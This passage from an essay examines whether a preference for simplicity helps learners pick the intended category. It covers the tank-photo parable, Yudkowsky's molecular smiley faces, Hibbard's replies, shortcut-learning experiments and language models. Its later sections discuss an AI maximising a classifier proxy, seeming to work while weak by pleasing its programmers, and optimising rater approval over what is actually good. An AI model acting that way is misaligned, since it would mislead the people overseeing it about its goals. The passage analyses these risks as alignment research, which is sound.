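But the answer is a stronger defence of prediction than of simplicity. Like the earlier limit on squared error, these limits depend on the weight of the true source, not on its simplicity. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, also shows that the weighted average is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well for every source on the list and better for at least one. This is a kind of dominance, but it doesn't favour short programs, and Hutter says it doesn't settle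 which weights to use.

Hutter gives a separate Occam's razor argument that the best weight for a source whose shortest program has K bits is 2^(−K). No other weights that a program can compute exceed these by more than a constant factor, so they can't improve the limits by more than a constant amount. This result matters for long sequences, but as with the invariance theorem, the constant is too large to determine the order of h1 and h2.

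### What the reply takes for granted

Hutter's limits assume that the true source is on the list. Hutter shows that if it isn't, but a source on the list is close to it, the limit on D increases by the total divergence between the two. This is harmless if the total stays small. But if the closest source on the list diverges from the true one by 0.02 nats at every step, the total reaches 200 nats after 10,000 predictions and keeps growing.

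The limits also assume that the user's actions don't affect what happens next, which was Kelly's complaint about learning theory. A weather forecast meets this condition, but a blood bank's decisions may not. If the bank publishes how it screens donations, some people may stop donating and others may start, which would change the infection rate it was trying to predict.

Establishing that one detector dominates another can take a lot of data when the margin is very small, as it is where C dominates B. If C flagged 59% of infected samples instead of 60%, neither would dominate the other. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,400 infected samples. A's dominance over B is much easier to establish, but nobody would have disputed it.

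A more basic requirement is that everyone wants to predict the same thing. Blackwell's theorem compares signals about a given set of states. If the states are "tank" and "no tank", a perfect tank classifier dominates a classifier that detects clouds. If they are "cloudy" and "sunny", the cloud classifier dominates. Using all four combinations as states favors neither task, but then neither classifier dominates, because each is useful for something that the other isn't. So the theorem can rank tank detectors for every army, however it weighs missed tanks against false alarms, but it can't settle whether to predict tanks, as the army wants, or clouds, as the solar company wants.

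### Choosing what to predict well

One way to avoid choosing between utility functions is to predict everything. A system that reports both tanks and clouds dominates both single-purpose classifiers, because each user can ignore the part they don't need. Legg's view that an agent should learn regularities before it has a use for them lends some support to this approach.

But there is no end to the regularities that could be studied. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that even a superintelligence isn't an unlimited intelligence and "would still have to choose what to think about". Yudkowsky gave an example of something nobody bothers to work out: whether the numbers that computers use for a sentence's characters add up to a total with two square factors. The question has a definite answer for every sentence, and anyone could calculate it. Legg agreed that doing so would be a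 waste of time, but he denied that morality was like this, because people's moral views explain so much of what they do.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people believe differs from finding out whether they are right. Suppose Bob thinks a locked safe contains a diamond. An observer who wants to predict Bob needs to know about this belief, but doesn't need to know whether it is true as long as Bob can't open the safe. Two observers could therefore predict Bob equally well even if only one of them had ever tried to find out what was in the safe.

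Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, turns the choice into a calculation. It asks how many bits per object someone needs in order to store a description that is good enough. The answer is

R(D) = the smallest I(*X*; *X̂*) for which the average of *d*(*X*, *X̂*) is at most D

D now stands for the permitted distortion, not a divergence. *X* is the original object, *X̂* is the description, and I is the information in bits that one carries about the other. The function *d*, called the distortion measure, is the penalty for describing a particular object in a particular way. It is a loss function, and we can't get an answer from the theory until somebody supplies one.

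Suppose half the photographs in a large collection contain tanks, half were taken on cloudy days, and the two features are independent. A learner has one bit of memory per photograph. It can encode many photographs together, which lets it divide the memory between the two features in any proportion. The table shows the best division for four loss functions.

| Cost of an error about tanks, compared with clouds | Wrong about tanks | Wrong about clouds |
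|---|---|---|
| Only tanks matter | 0% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.6% | 36% |
| Equal | 11% | 11% |
| Only clouds matter | 50% | 0% |

All four learners use the same amount of memory, and each uses it as well as possible for its purpose. None of them dominates another as a signal about both features. "Make the best predictions you can with one bit" is therefore an incomplete instruction, even though it concerns only prediction. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes the same situation for communication channels. Once the utility function is fixed, the question is how much decision-relevant information each channel preserves.

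With two bits per photograph, the learner can store both answers without error, which dominates every row of the table. But a real photograph has far more than two features that someone might care about, and a learner that can't store them all needs a loss function to decide which to leave out.

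## When conditions change and the fitted classifiers come apart

Even someone who has decided what to predict and how bad each error is has to assume that new cases will resemble the training data. The error bounds and tests on held-back data both cover only the distribution P that produced the examples. If people use the classifier under different conditions (distribution shift), the bounds no longer apply as stated.

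Sometimes a weaker limit survives. Suppose the correct labels stay the same, and the new distribution Q makes no object more than *c* times as common as it was under P. Then

risk under Q ≤ *c* × risk under P

because each object that *h* gets wrong counts at most *c* times as much as before. Take the versions of h1 and h2 on forty attributes that both fit 1,000 examples, each with a risk of at most about 2%. If no object becomes more than ten times as common, the limit for each rises to 20%. But if Q contains objects that P never produced, no value of *c* is large enough, and the training data don't limit the risk at all.

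If the rare objects on which h1 and h2 disagree become common, at least one of the rules must start making many errors, and we can't tell which from the training or test scores. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), they found it throughout machine learning, in models that had equivalent scores in training but behaved differently in use. An auditor could find the disagreements between the competing COMPAS models because they involved people in the existing records, but underspecified models may not disagree until conditions change.

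### The tank photographs

The standard illustration is the story of the army neural network. Yudkowsky tells it in *Magical Categories* but says it may not be true. He has seen several versions and never found an original source.

In his version, the US Army wanted to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a network on half of each set, and it then labelled the other 100 photographs correctly. But in the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

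The researchers' test was a good one for photographs like theirs. A classifier with a risk above 3% on such photographs would have less than a 5% chance of classifying all 100 correctly. But their photographs included only two of the four possible combinations.

| Photograph | Number in the researchers' set | Label from "tank" | Label from "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy day | 100 | 1 | 1 |
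| Tank, sunny day | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No tank, cloudy day | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No tank, sunny day | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the Pentagon's photographs contained all four combinations equally often, the "cloudy" classifier would label half of them correctly, no better than chance. A few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have helped the researchers, even though a million more from the first and last rows wouldn't have.

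A preference for simplicity would have rejected one bad classifier, a list of the training photographs with their labels. Yudkowsky mentions that a network could have memorised such a list, and that the researchers' test ruled this out. But the same preference would also have chosen "cloudy" over "tank". Yvain couldn't see which of the two was more complex, but "cloudy" seems fairly clearly simpler when both are defined in terms of pixels. A program can measure brightness by adding up the pixel values and comparing the total with a threshold, while nobody knows a comparably short program for finding a camouflaged tank. So the simpler rule is the wrong one for the army. The story is a parable, so it can't show how often this happens, only that it can happen even when a classifier scores perfectly on new photographs.

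### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky's main example is Hibbard's 2001 plan to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted to build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that far more classifications are possible than any realistic training data could rule out. An image is a positive example only of some particular concept, and it contains no extra bit that marks it as positive.

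He then imagines two data sets. The first is the training data, in which three smiles are labelled "+" and eight other things (four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car) are labelled "−". The second contains eleven unlabelled items that the machine encounters after it has become far more intelligent than people: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two "nanofactories" (microscopic factories) and two molecular smiley faces. One way of labelling the new items puts only the smile in the positive class, and another also includes the two molecular smiley faces. Both are consistent with all the training data, as are the other 2,046 ways of labelling the eleven items.

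The machine's inductive bias determines which of these classifiers it chooses, but for Yudkowsky the correct one depends on what the user wants. The user labelled the first data set with a concept in mind, and the labels show only the part of it that those eleven examples happened to involve. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, but Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard knows he doesn't want a machine to make such faces. Someone sorting works of art would probably say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

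A concept can also need decisions that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky points out that photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Life support didn't exist then, so the considerations that make the modern case difficult didn't influence the labels.

This argument seems right about smiles, but the tank case is more like the earlier example of poison, where the facts determine the boundary once people have decided what to predict. With "smile" or "murder", people may have to decide part of the boundary themselves when a new case arises. A preference for short rules doesn't help with either kind of case. It might even favour the wrong extension of "smile", since two dots and a curve are probably easier to describe in pixels than human facial expressions.

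Using a classifier as a goal makes the shift worse. Suppose a smile classifier is wrong about only one in a million of the images that people normally encounter. A machine whose goal is to produce as many positives as possible will search beyond those images for whatever is easiest to make that the classifier labels a smile. If that is a molecular smiley face, nearly everything the machine makes will be an error. Yudkowsky adds that the machine would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could then get smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

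### Telling cases apart and classifying them

Hibbard had already replied to the smiley-face example in 2006, when it appeared in a draft of a book chapter. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, because the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He noted that even simple neural networks can learn that distinction.

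Yudkowsky agreed that any capable machine could distinguish the two. Different images are different strings of 0s and 1s, so a program can tell them apart by comparing the strings. The question is how the machine classifies each image. He also argued that if the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect tanks from the same photographs and labels, they would have called that stupid too. In his view, a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same examples.

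Hibbard made his better argument in a June 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, which also contains Yudkowsky's points about the tanks. He argued that people depend on agreeing about classifications and mostly do agree, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He also no longer wanted to fix the machine's idea of happiness in advance, and thought the machine should keep learning.

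This is a reasonable answer to the example, because people agree that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. But it adds a target that wasn't in the images. When Yudkowsky suggested replacing "recognise as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", Hibbard accepted the change. The reward for agreement is a utility function, and it makes one extension of the labels better than the other. Hibbard also claimed agreement only for cases where a consensus exists, which leaves out cases like life support.

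Legg made his prediction about good abstractions, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, while arguing that a superintelligent machine wouldn't confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. He thought it might still fill the world with happy faces if somebody gave it that goal. According to Legg, the tank network failed because it learned from scratch, using a few examples that all had the same bias. He thought a machine that had processed huge amounts of information from many sources would avoid such errors for common categories. He expected it to form good models of happiness and kindness, and suspected that it wouldn't be very hard to open up its "brain", find these models and make them its goals.

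Yudkowsky answered that each thing fits more than one abstraction. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and a good for sale. The smile of someone whose face is half burned away is clearly unusual, but noticing this doesn't settle whether it counts as a smile. Legg admitted that he wasn't sure about that case.

Yudkowsky also doubted that learning to predict people would produce the right category. People react well to cocaine, and to arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. A system that only has to predict when people will say "yes" should count both among the causes of a "yes". Suppose people label actions as good or bad. The rules "this is good" and "people will call this good" differ only where the labellers make mistakes. In those cases the second rule fits the training data better, so more data of the same kind would favour it.

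One commenter suggested that a classifier could have a third answer for unusual cases and ask a person about them. This would work for the molecular smiley faces if the machine represents them as unlike anything in its training data. The commenter also warned that the classifier might lack the relevant attribute altogether, just as a colour-blind person can't sort by colour. The tank network could have had this problem. If it measured only brightness, it would not have flagged a tank photographed on a sunny day as unusual, because the photo's brightness is ordinary.

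### Networks and the easier feature

Researchers have built artificial versions of the tank problem to see which rule a network learns. They usually give each object two features that predict the label in training, one easier to learn than the other, and then test the network on objects where the two features no longer occur together. An easy feature that stops predicting the label outside the training data is called a shortcut.

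In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class combined a 0 with a car, and the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photograph was replaced. Larger networks, ensembles and several special training methods had the same problem.

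The 2026 work uses the same task to argue that networks do generally learn about the photographs, judging by the highest-ranked components of what they learn. The two findings may be compatible, because a network could contain information about trucks that has little effect on its answers. The experiment also does not show that the networks were wrong, because the labels fit "0 or 1" and "car or truck" equally well. Classifying by digit is a problem only for someone who wants to sort vehicles.

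Similar shortcuts appear in language tasks. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, predicted whether one sentence follows from another partly by how many words they share. That often works, but it fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which share every word even though neither follows from the other.

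It is tempting to conclude that networks simply choose the rule with the shortest description. A small model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows why this isn't quite right. Each object has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1, and the learner sees two numbers:

β_c *y* and β_s *a*

The first always has the same sign as the label. In the second, *a* is also 1 or −1, but it equals *y* only with probability α. The constants β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features. The model predicts that the learner will favour the unreliable feature when

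β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

If both weights start at zero, the left side is proportional to the first update to the weight on the unreliable feature, and the right side to the first update to the weight on the reliable one. With α = 0.95 and β_c = 1, the unreliable feature's weight gets the larger update if the feature's strength is above about 1.11. With α = 0.75, the strength has to be above 2. In simulations, the learner's behavior changed at the point the formula predicts.

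Both rules are equally short, since each uses only the sign of one number. The learner's preference comes from the size of the numbers, which can depend on the units. Recording the second feature in centimetres instead of metres would multiply β_s by 100 and could change which feature the learner favours. This behaviour is unrelated to description length, although it is usually called "simplicity bias".

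*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) separates two influences on which feature a network uses: how reliably the feature predicts the training labels and how easy it is to extract from the input. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that a network can use an easy feature even when a harder one predicts better.

The preference need not be permanent. *When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes that a capable network can overcome it once the shortcut can't reduce the loss any further. Suppose a shortcut works for 99% of the training examples. Under the logarithmic loss, the push from each example is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At first, with every probability at 1/2, the examples that follow the shortcut outweigh the exceptions by 99 to 1. Later, the network might give the correct label a probability of 99.99%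 when the shortcut works and 0.01% when it doesn't. The exceptions then outweigh the other examples by about 101 to 1. This requires some exceptions in the training data, and the tank photographs had none.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

A preference for simplicity can lead to a shortcut or prevent one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict which will happen, using minimum description length. For a model *p* and N training examples, they compare

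L(*p*) + N × D(*p*)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions aren't perfect. As usual with this method, more data favour more complicated models. A more complicated but more accurate model takes over from a simpler one when

N = (difference in L) / (difference in D)

Three kinds of model could classify pictures of birds. A shortcut model might use the background, since water birds usually appear in front of water. A robust model uses the bird itself. The third kind uses everything, including subtle clues about where a picture came from, which improve its predictions in training but can cause errors in a new place. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

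| Model | L | D | Best when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 bits | 0.3 bits | below 5,000 |
| Robust | 1,100 bits | 0.1 bits | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| Everything | 11,100 bits | 0 bits | above 100,000 |

Below 5,000 examples, the preference for short descriptions leads the learner to the shortcut. Between 5,000 and 100,000, it protects the learner from the misleading clues. Above 100,000, it no longer does, and more data make the model less reliable under new conditions.

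To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A pattern at the edge of the image was a complicated one, because using it meant memorising many random patterns. In one set of experiments, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when there were more. In another, they switched from shape to the edge patterns as the data increased. The first switch took less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more patterns. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The observed switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones.

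This is impressive evidence that the theory describes what these networks do. However, Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on data where only one feature is useful and measuring how quickly they learn. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples, and the order of the features could be different for another kind of learner. The theory also doesn't predict which features will stay reliable. Someone who wants to stop in the middle range has to know that the digit matters rather than the colour.

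The training procedure can also change which feature a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, which learns the strongest features first, with Muon, a newer method that learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. They call gradient descent's tendency its simplicity bias. Their training images showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. In the test images, the pixel's position indicated a different digit. Networks trained with gradient descent mostly followed the handwriting, while those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon became the better method for recognizing the handwriting, because gradient descent now learned the pixel first.

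The pixel is surely the simpler feature by description length, since a classifier needs only a table of ten positions to use it. Yet the method with the "simplicity bias" favoured the handwriting as long as the pixel was faint.

The paper's second experiment supports simplicity more than the first. Networks had to learn one small task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with gradient descent and with a simplified version of Muon both learned these 14 perfectly, but only the one trained with gradient descent gave the right answers for the other 35. Its middle layer was also simpler, with about four independent directions, as many as the task needed, while the other network's layer had many more. However, the task was built so that a single shared rule was correct for every combination, which is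 what a preference for simplicity assumes.

### Whether the intended category is simple

If simplicity works when the correct rule is simple, it matters whether categories like "smile" are. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate their complexity, because the values that determine the boundaries stay in the background. The post *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?* (2012) agrees that "smile" is complex by itself, but argues that it may be simple for a learner that already has a lot of information about people. It defines the relative complexity of *x*, given *y*, as

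K(*x* | *y*) = K(*x* and *y* together) − K(*y*)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The learner should compress a large collection of photographs, texts and historical records together with all its classifiers. The concept of a person would be useful for compressing the collection, so the learner would need it anyway, and a classifier that used it would cost only a little extra.

Suppose that describing "person" takes a million bits, "the expression of a happy person" takes 1,000 more, and a detector for smiley-face patterns takes 10,000. For a learner starting from nothing, the detector's description is about a hundred times shorter than that of the intended category, the happy expression. But if the learner already has the concept of a person, the intended category takes a tenth as many bits as the detector.

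This again recodes *a* into *a′*, but the language now comes from the collection of data. That makes the choice of language less arbitrary, and it is probably the best defence of simplicity for categories that people care about. It doesn't guarantee the right order, though. People draw many smiley faces, so the smiley-face pattern would also have a short description in a language based on human records.

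A commenter on the post objected that people's categories depend on usefulness as well as simplicity, and that somebody would still have to pick the right category from all those the learner had formed. The author answered that "person" would be useful even to a machine with completely different goals, and that a few positive and negative examples could identify a category. For instance, someone shown photographs of oranges and of other things can guess what the orange photographs have in common. But "good" and "what people call good" would both be simple to describe once a library of human writing had been compressed, and ordinary examples wouldn't distinguish between them.

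### What language models add to the dispute

Large language models train on collections of text much like the one the 2012 post imagined. In 2024 a reader revisited *Magical Categories* and reported that one of these models had classified the molecular smiley-face case as people do. The reader thought the essay put too much weight on the enormous number of possible classifiers and was too pessimistic about the inductive biases of real learning methods. The reader also noted that the essay had mocked the idea of training a network on chess games to produce winning moves, an approach that later worked.

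Another commenter replied that the answer was no surprise, because the model's training had rewarded responses that human raters liked, and raters like sensible answers about smiley faces. On this view, Yudkowsky never doubted that a capable machine could work out what people mean. He worried about which category the machine would pursue, since it could know a category without having it as a goal.

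A third commenter thought this made the essay's argument too easy to defend. They argued that "responses that raters like" is itself a complicated human category, the kind the essay had said training examples can't fully convey. If so, a model trained on ratings should have learned some other category and behaved strangely in new situations. Another reply was that failing to work out what raters like would be a lack of ability, which the essay never predicted for an advanced machine. Some participants questioned whether such models try to maximise their ratings at all.

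The model's answer supports Legg and the 2012 post on one point, that a learner with broad information about people can extend a human category to an odd case. But this is only one case, and a famous one. The model's training text may well have included discussions of molecular smiley faces, so the example may not have been new to it. The answer also provides little evidence about short rules themselves, since "smile" became easy to learn only with the help of a vast amount of human writing.

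A correct answer to a question also doesn't show what a model will do when it acts. "Do what is good" and "do what raters will approve" both lead to the sensible answer about smiley faces. They lead to different choices when an action is bad but looks good to the raters, and a question whose answer the raters already know can't test that case.
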